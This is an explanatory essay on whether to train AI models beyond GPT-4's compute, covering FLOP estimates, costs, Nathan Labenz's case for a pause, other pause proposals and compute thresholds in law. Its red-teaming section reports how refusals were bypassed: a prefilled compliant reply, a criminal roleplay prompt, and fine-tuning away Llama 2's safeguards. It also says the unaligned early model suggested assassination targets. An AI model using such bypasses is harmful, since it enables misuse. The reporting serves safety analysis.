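# Whether to Keep Scaling AI Training Past GPT-4, and How to Decide

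## Training compute and what lies past GPT-4

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it rather than writing its rules by hand. Training means running an enormous amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing them slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which had probably taken more training compute than any earlier model. Some observers argued at the time that the main open question about AI was whether anyone should train a model with ten to a hundred times as much, when nobody knew what such a model could do. Developers have since gone part of the way, and they face the same choice each time they consider training a larger model.

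### Counting operations

The size of a training run is measured as a total number of FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed and is easily confused with the total. Because the totals have about 26 digits, people compare runs by orders of magnitude, where one order is a factor of ten and two orders are a factor of a hundred.

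Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that the field still uses:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words that make up the training text. The six comes from two steps. To predict the next token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations. It then works backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

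Meta published both inputs for its largest Llama 3.1 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024): 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure. The rule leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, but this adds only about 4% for a model of this shape, according to the fuller formula of Kaplan and colleagues. Some newer models, called "mixture-of-experts" models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters as N.

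OpenAI has never published the inputs for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates 2.1×10^25 FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run, so Llama 3.1 405B took a little under twice as much. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites the firm SemiAnalysis, which concluded from leaked data that OpenAI ran about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At an A100's top speed of about 3×10^14 FLOP per second, that comes to about 6×10^25 FLOP. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If these averaged a third of their top speed, the total would be about 2×10^25.

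Ten times GPT-4's training compute is therefore about 2×10^26 FLOP, and a hundred times is about 2×10^27. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.14×10^23 FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), so GPT-4 took about 67 times as much. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would be a somewhat bigger step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Where named models fall

Most of the figures below come from outside the companies concerned.

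| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1×10^23 | 0.015 | Published parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1×10^25 | 1 | Outside estimate, low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8×10^25 | 1.8 | Meta |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4×10^25 | 3 | Outside estimate, low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26 | 7 | Outside estimate, speculative |
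| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26 | 22 | Outside estimate, partly from xAI's statements |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5×10^26 | 24 | Outside estimate, partly from xAI's statements |

When a developer discloses neither the hardware nor the number of parameters and training tokens, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, the estimate was more than four times the true figure.

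GPT-4.5 may have passed the tenfold mark or fallen well short of it. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that training the model took 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 90 to 165 days. It said it had better evidence for the chips and the duration than for the FLOP. If those chips ran at 40% of top speed, the total was between about 1.2×10^26 and 5.6×10^26 FLOP, two to nine times the figure in the table.

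The compute estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are somewhat better supported. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours (one chip running for one hour), but warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. To perform 5×10^26 FLOP in those hours, the chips would have had to average 57% of their top speed at standard precision, whereas Meta managed 38 to 43% for Llama. Faster, lower-precision arithmetic could explain the gap, as could an error in either the FLOP or the chip-hour figure. At Meta's rate, the same hours would yield about 3.5×10^26 FLOP, still well over ten times GPT-4's training compute.

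Little public information exists about how much compute the closed models of 2026 took to train. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a model from 2025, as the largest known training run. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times as much as GPT-4. Greenblatt inferred this from Anthropic's overall supply of chips and called it speculation, and the essay found no reliable estimates for recent models. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, had earlier told Transformer that he expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Some model has almost certainly been trained with ten times GPT-4's compute, but nobody outside the companies can say how close any has come to a hundred times.

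### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

A developer can spend compute on a model in three ways, and only two of them count as training.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

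Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics or programming, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make this work at much larger scale, which led to "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of later training matches what used to take $200 million plus $2 million. The tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies with the test, but the saving explains why GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary, because developers were scaling up reinforcement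 learning so fast that it would soon cost as much as pretraining.

Each operation also takes more chip time in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run at 15 to 35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the time is spent generating the attempts.

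Inference is the compute that a finished model uses to answer. It needs only the forward step, so each token takes about 2N operations, instead of the 6N used in training. For Llama 3.1 405B that is 8×10^11 FLOP per token, which is trivial beside the training run but recurs with every token for every user. Since training takes 6ND operations, total inference compute matches training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. A developer can also improve answers by letting a model reason for longer, and a count of training compute leaves out that extra compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025.

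Even in the research half, most spending goes to work other than the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training text, and models that were never released. It is also unclear whether a small model's total should include the training of a large model that wrote its training text. Epoch AI raises this question but doesn't answer it. The estimates for named models in the table above exclude failed attempts and trial runs.

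### Effective compute

Two training runs that use the same number of FLOP can produce models of quite different quality, partly because they split the compute differently between parameters and text. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, a model a hundred times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, trained on a hundred times more text, would take the same compute, as would a model a hundred times larger trained on a hundredth of the text. Both would perform poorly, because the first has too few parameters to absorb the text and the second has too little text to set its parameters. Before the main run, Meta's engineers trained models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets, from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, and measured how badly each model predicted text it had not seen. At each budget the errors formed a U-shaped curve, with the best model at the bottom. The engineers extrapolated from these results to 3.8×10^25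 FLOP, which pointed to a model with 402 billion parameters. The curves also flattened as budgets grew, so a slightly wrong split does little harm at large scale.

Developers did not always know how best to divide compute between model size and training text. The 2020 results of Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with a hundred times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger and the training text only 3.5 times longer. Meta's 2024 fit implied a model about 9 times larger and a text about 11 times longer. Google's DeepMind showed the difference in practice with two models trained with nearly equal compute, both around 5.5×10^23 FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. DeepMind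 found that Chinchilla was clearly better.

Better text and small technical changes also help. For Llama 3, Meta adopted a new way of cutting text into tokens that fits 3.94 characters of English into each one, up from 3.17, so the same number of operations covers 24% more text. When Meta ended the pretraining of its 8-billion-parameter model with practice problems from two mathematics tests, the model's scores on those tests rose by 24% and 6.4%. The same method made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, so a gain at one size may not carry over to another.

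Effective compute is an attempt to put all this into one number. The blogger tmychow defines it in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* as physical compute multiplied by compute efficiency. If a new method reaches the old result with a quarter of the operations, a run of 2×10^25 FLOP with that method has an effective compute of 8×10^25 FLOP, measured against the old one. The multiplier is much harder to measure than the FLOP, because it depends on which older method and which test are used for comparison. But it matters for any proposal to stop at a given number of FLOP, because effective compute can keep rising while physical compute stays the same.

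### Chips, power, money and months

Dividing a run's FLOP by the FLOP one chip delivers in an hour gives the number of chip-hours it needs. An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. The table assumes that chips operate at 40% of that speed, as in Meta's run, that each rents for $2 an hour, and that the run lasts 100 days. The power figures use Epoch AI's allowances for cooling and for equipment other than the chips.

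| Size of run | H100-hours | Rent | H100s for 100 days | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 14 million | $28 million | 5,900 | 10 megawatts |
| 2×10^26 FLOP (tenfold) | 140 million | $280 million | 59,000 | 100 megawatts |
| 2×10^27 FLOP (hundredfold) | 1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | 590,000 | 1,000 megawatts |

These numbers are optimistic. Big clusters break down often (Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone), and Josh You estimates in Transformer that a hundredfold run would take 800,000 H100s for several months. A longer run needs fewer chips. Epoch AI assumes that runs can last from two to nine months, and at nine months the hundredfold run would need roughly 220,000. Newer chips also lower the count because each does more work. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the actual training run for Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours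 of electricity.

The rental price understates the barrier, because nobody can rent half a million connected chips for just a few months, so somebody has to build the site first. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. A hundredfold run would use more than four-fifths of it for those 100 days.

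In 2023 the hundredfold run would have taken anyone too long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of that year, and the run would have occupied all of them for about nineteen months. Two years later OpenAI had 1.7 million. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, 615,000. On these figures the run would take 100 days on a third of OpenAI's chips, half of Anthropic's, or nearly all of SpaceXAI's.

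Rent alone is no longer an obstacle for the leading developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so $2.8 billion in rent is less than a month of its spending. Other developers have far fewer resources. Denain and Wu report from MiniMax's stock-market filing that the company spent $141 million in a year on all its research and development compute, half the cost of even the tenfold run. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

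Epoch AI thinks the five leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of it, so a newcomer who wanted to rent enough for a hundredfold run would have very few companies to rent from.

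## The argument for stopping at GPT-4 scale

In 2023 nobody could have finished a training run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's in a reasonable time. Some people who opposed attempting one admired GPT-4. Nathan Labenz, founder of the video-advertising company Waymark, was among the first outsiders to use the model. He thought it would transform the economy and wanted as many people as possible to have it, but he also wanted developers to stop at that scale for a while.

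OpenAI gave Waymark early access to GPT-4 in late August 2022, and Labenz dropped his other work for two months to test it. During that time he joined OpenAI's red team, a group of outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. Two weeks after the public launch in March 2023, he described his findings on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*.

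### What Labenz tested

Labenz wanted to know how much the model could do and how well OpenAI had it under control. To test its abilities, he replayed real consultations he had had with a doctor, a dentist, an immigration lawyer and others, and compared the model's advice with the advice he had paid for. In one test he told it that a dentist had left a blob of white material on the back of a tooth, hoping that pressure from his tongue would straighten the tooth. The model replied that this did not sound like standard practice. It listed what the blob might be and mentioned that dentists harden one such material with ultraviolet light. Labenz then remembered the light. The model's advice on removal matched what a second dentist had done, except that it predicted a numbing injection. A conversation like this could last about 45 minutes and cost about a dollar at launch prices.

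These tests were fairly lenient. Labenz is neither a doctor nor a lawyer, and he checked the answers against his own memory. But he says that most of the successes came on the first attempt and that he did not cherry-pick them. He came to call the model "human-level, but not human-like".

Labenz also tested whether GPT-4 could pursue a goal by itself. He gave it a way to run its own code, a search tool, and instructions for splitting a goal into parts and handing each part to a fresh copy of itself. GPT-4 followed the instructions right away but failed on small details. Labenz asked whether Queen Elizabeth II, who had recently died, after the model's training data ended, was still alive. The model searched the web, opened a relevant page, and wrote code that checked the headline for one exact phrase announcing her death. The phrase was not there, so the program reported that she was alive,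 and the model approved this answer when it reviewed its work. Labenz concluded that GPT-4 was too weak to get out of control and was probably safe to release. He trusted the Alignment Research Center, a specialist nonprofit, more than his own judgment, and its tests supported the same conclusion.

The early version also alarmed Labenz because, as far as he could tell, nobody had yet trained it to refuse anything. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the training strengthens whatever earns high ratings. When testers asked how to kill as many people as possible, it answered, and it would keep discussing the plan for another ten rounds. When Labenz posed as someone desperate to slow AI progress, it ended up suggesting targeted assassination, then named people and gave reasons for choosing each one. He later asked older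 models the question about mass killing, and they also answered, but they lacked the knowledge to be useful.

OpenAI then supplied a "Safety" edition that it expected to refuse such requests. Labenz later described this in a podcast episode that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, replayed in December 2023. The new edition refused when he asked directly, but it answered as before when he typed the first few words of a cheerful reply and let it continue. He told OpenAI's staff that GPT-4 was probably fine but that he was worried about the next model, and they would not tell him what they had planned. He went to an OpenAI board member, who had not yet tried GPT-4, and soon afterwards OpenAI removed him from the programme.

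His opinion of the company then improved considerably. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on a model weaker than GPT-4 but held up much better against his old prompts than the Safety edition had. OpenAI also spent six months on GPT-4 before releasing it. By August 2023 he found it hard to imagine a better group of people in charge of the leading companies. He still wanted them to stop, so his argument cannot depend on believing that OpenAI was careless.

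### The "Goldilocks moment"

Labenz ended the March 2023 episode by calling the present a "Goldilocks moment". Models could do most routine, well-documented work, which would give ordinary people cheap access to expertise, but they could not yet make scientific discoveries and were not strong enough to escape human control. His slogan was to "enjoy our AI servants before we try for AI scientists". An AI scientist worried him partly because whoever had it could make unlimited copies and run them in parallel.

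He was less clear about where to stop. In that episode he hoped nobody would go "1000x" past the current point without understanding it better, but he also opposed the next "quantum leap", whatever that turned out to be. A thousand times GPT-4's training compute is about 2×10^28 FLOP, far beyond any known run. In November 2023 he set a much closer limit, telling Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that GPT-4 was in a "sweet spot" and that by GPT-5 "all bets are off". Training compute grew about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so another step of that size falls within the range of ten to a hundred times GPT-4. He also said progress might slow by itself, because GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million and a much more capable system might cost $1 billion or $10 billion.

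The name "GPT-5" turned out to be a poor marker of scale, because the model OpenAI released under that name probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

In the same interview Labenz described himself as an "adoption accelerationist and a hyperscaling pauser". To support adoption, he liked to cite a study which found that Waymo's driverless taxis had caused no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, when human drivers would have caused about four. He explained in the second half of the 80,000 Hours conversation that a driverless car can do only one thing and will not unexpectedly start doing science. His caution applied to systems that are both general and more capable than people.

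Labenz never set his case out formally. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Models of GPT-4's class already offer large benefits that people and firms have not yet taken up.
2. Nobody can say in advance what a much larger model will be able to do.
3. Developers cannot reliably control such a model, or tell whether it is deceiving them.
4. Nobody could undo some of the harms it might cause.
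5. So developers should wait for better understanding before they start larger runs.

### Unused value and slow adoption

If people have barely begun to use the models they have, the downside of a pause is smaller than it seems. Labenz gave the example of Detroit, where he lives. Many residents don't receive public benefits they qualify for, because city staff have no time to go through every case file. A model could read all the files and flag likely matches for a person to check. Labenz thought the technology was ready, but the city government needed someone to get it working there.

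The history of his own company, Waymark, suggests something different. Throughout the 2010s, Waymark looked for useful language software and found nothing good enough for its customers. GPT-3 could write, but it produced acceptable first drafts of video scripts only in late 2021, after OpenAI let customers train it further on their own examples. GPT-4 was the first model he had seen that could write an acceptable draft from instructions alone. Each time, the technology became useful when a better model crossed some threshold. On this view, people may be leaving a model unused because it is not quite good enough, and a better model would fix that.

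Figures from 2026 are compatible with both accounts. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a US Census Bureau survey question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, compared with 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before.

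More than three years after GPT-4 came out, nearly four in five American firms were not using AI by the Census measure, even though they could buy far stronger models. This supports Labenz's argument, since weak models are unlikely to explain all of this. Some of these firms may need something better still, but for many the obstacle is probably old software, legal worries, or that nobody has looked into it.

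McKinsey's figures are harder to interpret. More large companies are using agents, but the share of companies that can see the result in their profits hasn't grown. This could be because agents still make too many mistakes, or because companies have to reorganise their work before a new tool raises profits and most haven't done so yet.

Surveys of firms can't settle whether GPT-4-scale models have unused value. A count of users doesn't measure how much each firm gets out of AI, and it leaves out the person who asks a chatbot about a child's rash instead of paying for an appointment, which is the sort of benefit Labenz cared about most. A more informative test would have been to hold the models fixed for a few years and see whether people kept finding new uses for them, but nobody ran it because developers kept releasing better models. The claim of unused value looks right for advice, drafting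 and routine analysis, but it is doubtful for jobs that an agent must complete alone, which GPT-4 failed to do in Labenz's own test.

Even if GPT-4 has unused value, that is not a reason to stop scaling, because a developer can sell GPT-4 and train its successor at the same time. The unused value only means that less would be lost by pausing for other reasons.

### Not knowing what comes next

OpenAI would have argued that a larger model is partly predictable. Developers can estimate a planned model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, by extrapolating from smaller runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested in 2023 that the company could also forecast some abilities.

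Labenz answered that nobody can tell from a loss figure which tasks the model will be able to do. Brockman himself had said at GPT-4's launch that people at OpenAI each had a favourite task that the last model failed, and that they tried it on the new one to see if it would succeed. Staff who could forecast abilities would have had less need to do that. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted later that year that he could not say what GPT-5 would do that GPT-4 couldn't.

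A harder objection is that uncertainty about the next model does not by itself favour stopping or continuing. Most of the surprises that Labenz found in GPT-4 delighted him, and someone who had stopped at GPT-3 for fear of the unknown would have missed all of them. Uncertainty favours waiting only if the bad surprises would do more harm than the good ones would do good, or would be harder to reverse. The case for stopping therefore depends heavily on Labenz's beliefs about control and permanent harm.

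### Control and deception

By launch, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse requests for help with violence, and Labenz agreed that it did this quite well. The early version was arguably just unfinished, and so a poor basis for judging the released model.

He had a counterexample, though. During the red-teaming, he had told the model that it was a criminal, that its job was to trick someone into revealing their mother's maiden name, and that it might go to jail if the victim grew suspicious. The model played along. He reported this to OpenAI in the proper format, then tried the same prompt on the launch version and the June 2023 version. It worked both times. The November 2023 version refused until he removed the most incriminating words. A developer that needs more than a year to partly fix a failure that a tester keeps reporting will probably miss others that nobody has reported.

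Safeguards also proved easy to remove. Meta had trained its Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests, and the model reportedly refused even to say where to buy a Coke. Because Meta had published the model's parameters, anyone could train it further, and researchers found that about a hundred examples were enough to remove the refusals. Labenz said such training cost a few dollars.

In all of these cases, the model did what its user asked. They show that developers struggled to prevent misuse, not that a model would act against its own developers. Labenz had much less evidence about deception in 2023. He had never seen GPT-4 deceive its own user, although he had heard of some early reports from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests for this. He worried that nobody credible claimed to be able to detect deception if it occurred. That is a good reason to develop a test before training a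 more capable model, but it is not evidence that such a model would deceive anyone.

Others would say that developers learn to control models by building them. OpenAI got better at refusals because it had models to practise on and, after ChatGPT's release, many people trying to break one. Labenz accepted much of this, which is partly why he approved of releasing ChatGPT with a weaker model first. But he thought developers could still learn plenty from the existing models. In 2023 researchers found that they could steer a model's answers by adding a concept, such as safety, to its internal calculations partway through, and he told 80,000 Hours that he would love to see such methods mature before GPT-5 arrived. However, a method that works on GPT-4 may fail on a stronger model, and developers can't find that out by working on GPT-4. A pause can at most ensure that they have learned what they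 can from existing models.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Labenz said less about permanent harm than about any other part of the argument. His closest remarks were about extinct species. Humans arrived with a few abilities that other species lacked, and the mammoths and Neanderthals are gone for good, mostly because early humans never thought about the matter. He saw no reason in that history to assume that the next powerful thing to appear would be good for us. The comparison proves little, because people design, train and test AI systems, and mammoths had no such control over humans.

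Another sensible objection is that training a model harms nobody. Training produces a file of numbers on a company's computers. If the tests go badly, the company can delete the file or keep it in-house, as OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for months. On this view, release is the step that requires care.

The answer depends on whether a company would shelve a model it had spent a fortune on. In November 2023, ten days before Labenz spoke to Wiblin, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days he was back. The columnist Ezra Klein concluded that the off button the board was supposed to be able to push did not exist. The episode was an imperfect test, because the board never fully explained its decision and the people involved denied that a specific dispute over safety had caused the dismissal. Wiblin thought that staff might have backed the board if it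 had made a persuasive case. Still, the episode gives little reason to rely on a company to shelve its most valuable product. A model's files can also spread. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies of Llama 2, and Labenz pointed out that the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb by stealing American secrets.

Wiblin raised the opposite worry, that waiting can also do permanent damage. Advanced AI might help prevent a pandemic, and some other disaster might strike before anyone has built it. Labenz replied with the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which rank AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, followed by an engineered pandemic, with volcanoes, asteroids and the rest far behind. If that is roughly right, a delay of "a couple of years, at a minimum" adds little risk from natural disasters. The estimates are a weaker answer to the point about pandemics, since AI could help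 stop an engineered one or help someone start it. Patients whom advanced AI might have saved could also die during the delay.

### From the premises to a pause

Someone could accept all four premises and still doubt that developers should wait, because waiting helps only if it produces understanding and someone can tell when there is enough. Labenz wanted developers to better understand what goes on inside their models and to have some confidence that they could catch deception, but he did not say how anyone would measure either.

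He also held a view that counts against a long pause. By August 2023 he had come to see a "compute overhang" as a real danger, because chips and data keep accumulating whatever the leading companies do, and if nobody uses them for a while, the next advance may come as a sudden jump. He thought such an advance was close to inevitable, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is so simple that a programmer can write one in perhaps 50 lines of code. If somebody banned it, he expected researchers to find a substitute fairly soon. He used this reasoning to defend OpenAI's decision to release the models it had already built, but it applies just as well to training. After a five-year halt, developers would have far more chips than when they stopped and could make the kind of sudden jump he wanted to avoid.

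His views are more consistent as a case for short pauses and small steps. He allowed for this approach in The Cognitive Revolution, saying that developers might one day use earlier results to show they could safely scale up to a given point.

Developers could also keep improving their products without building one model that does everything. Labenz favoured "safety through narrowness", an idea he credited to the researcher Eric Drexler. A company would offer many separate systems, each better than people in one field and weak outside it. Customers would lose the convenience of a single assistant, which Labenz enjoyed. Wiblin thought, and Labenz did not dispute, that this could gain a few years but would not last, because somebody else could still use the available chips and data to build a general system.

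### Three other proposals from 2023

The best-known call for a pause appeared within days of Labenz's episode. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted companies and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety rules, and wanted governments to enforce the pause if companies would not stop. They also made Labenz's point about unused value, and hoped for a long "AI summer" in which society could enjoy the AI it already had and adapt to it.

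The letter had a starting date and a minimum length, which Labenz's proposal lacked, but its threshold was stricter. Taken literally, "more powerful than GPT-4" rules out a model only slightly better than GPT-4, even if the improvement came from better methods and no extra compute, whereas Labenz objected to a leap. Six months was also very short for the problem he had in mind. Companies might agree on testing rules in that time, but nobody had grounds to expect a reliable way of detecting deception by the autumn.

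Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted the legal limit on training compute to fall over the years, to offset gains in effective compute. He expected that building a superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone on Earth, and that humanity would get no second attempt. His argument rests almost entirely on permanent harm and hardly depends on how much value people have yet to get out of GPT-4.

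Labenz would not rule out a catastrophe of that kind, but he refused to estimate its probability, and he was open to building very capable AI eventually. The disagreement over how long to stop comes mostly from different views of how likely catastrophe is. If disaster is the expected result, a ban should last until somebody has solved the problem, even if that takes decades, but if disaster is one of several possibilities, the benefits of each extra year of waiting have to outweigh the harms.

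Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covered AI for Vox, argued in *Is it time for a pause?* (2023) that the crucial moment to pause is when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete, though she would have begun slowing down immediately and slowed further over time. This approach saves the longest delay for when it matters most and lets people benefit from the models built between GPT-4 and that point. But it requires someone to recognise that point before training the next model, and Labenz wanted to stop at GPT-4 because he doubted that anyone could.

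## How the scaling decision differs from regulation

The March 2023 open letter called on AI companies to pause, and on governments to step in if the companies refused. These are separate demands, because a company can pause without a government order, and even many new AI laws could leave the size of its next model up to the company.

### Whether to train, and what to require

The scaling question is whether anyone should train a particular larger model. Regulation is about the duties, liabilities and limits that a state should impose on people who build and use AI, mostly for models that already exist or that somebody will build anyway.

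For now, executives at a handful of companies decide whether to keep scaling AI training. Legislatures, agencies and courts handle regulation, so voters have at least some say in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the scaling decision to executives. He was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower AI development in September 2026, when, in Karpf's view, Anthropic was winning the race.

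An executive has to decide on a training run before the model exists, using only older models, small trial runs and forecasts. A regulator usually acts later, when it can test the finished model or see how people have used it. Its rules can apply to the model, to a particular use such as screening job applicants, or to the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for rules on large companies, partly because a rule tied to a model's training compute may soon go out of date. Company rules are even less tied to the scaling decision, since they apply to a developer whether or not it trains a larger model.

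The decisions also differ in how easy they are to undo. A company that decides against a training run can change its mind a month later, having lost time and some use of its chips. If it goes ahead, it can't recover the money it spent or any copy of the model that leaks. A legislature can repeal almost any law, and a president can cancel an executive order quickly. But tightening a law later does nothing about the copies of a model that people downloaded under the looser version.

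### Where the answers come apart

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No law required the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted it. He wanted time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), and he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued.

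*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Hot Air, quotes a social media post claiming that Anthropic had missed its schedule and passed the delay off as restraint. The post offered no evidence, though outsiders can't easily rule the claim out, and in either case Anthropic set the date without a regulator.

The European Union regulates AI extensively but does not limit how large a model can be. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers products ranging from hiring software to chatbots and includes special duties for developers of the largest models. A developer that meets those duties may train a model a hundred or a thousand times the size of GPT-4.

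Individuals also combine the answers differently. Someone who shared Labenz's wish for both a pause and wide adoption could oppose most rules on GPT-4 without contradiction, because such rules might keep it out of places like Detroit's benefits office. Amodei takes nearly the opposite position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay. He asks for binding rules on developers but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

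### Compute figures in law

Several laws name a number of operations, which can make them look like limits on scale.

| Law | Compute figure | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
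| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Have a safety plan, security and a shutdown method before training; withhold models that are too dangerous | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish safety information and report serious incidents, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
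| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about training runs they were planning or had under way. They also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. Officials would therefore have known in advance about a run ten times the size of GPT-4's, but the order gave them no power to refuse it. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, which created a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes that process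 as voluntary.

EU regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", although its developer can try to persuade them otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's strongest remedies are to make the developer restrict the model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall it. The threshold is about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4.5 and both Grok models are all above it, so it has not stopped developers from going well past GPT-4.

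SB 1047 would have gone furthest, requiring a developer to have a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely before training began. It would also have barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

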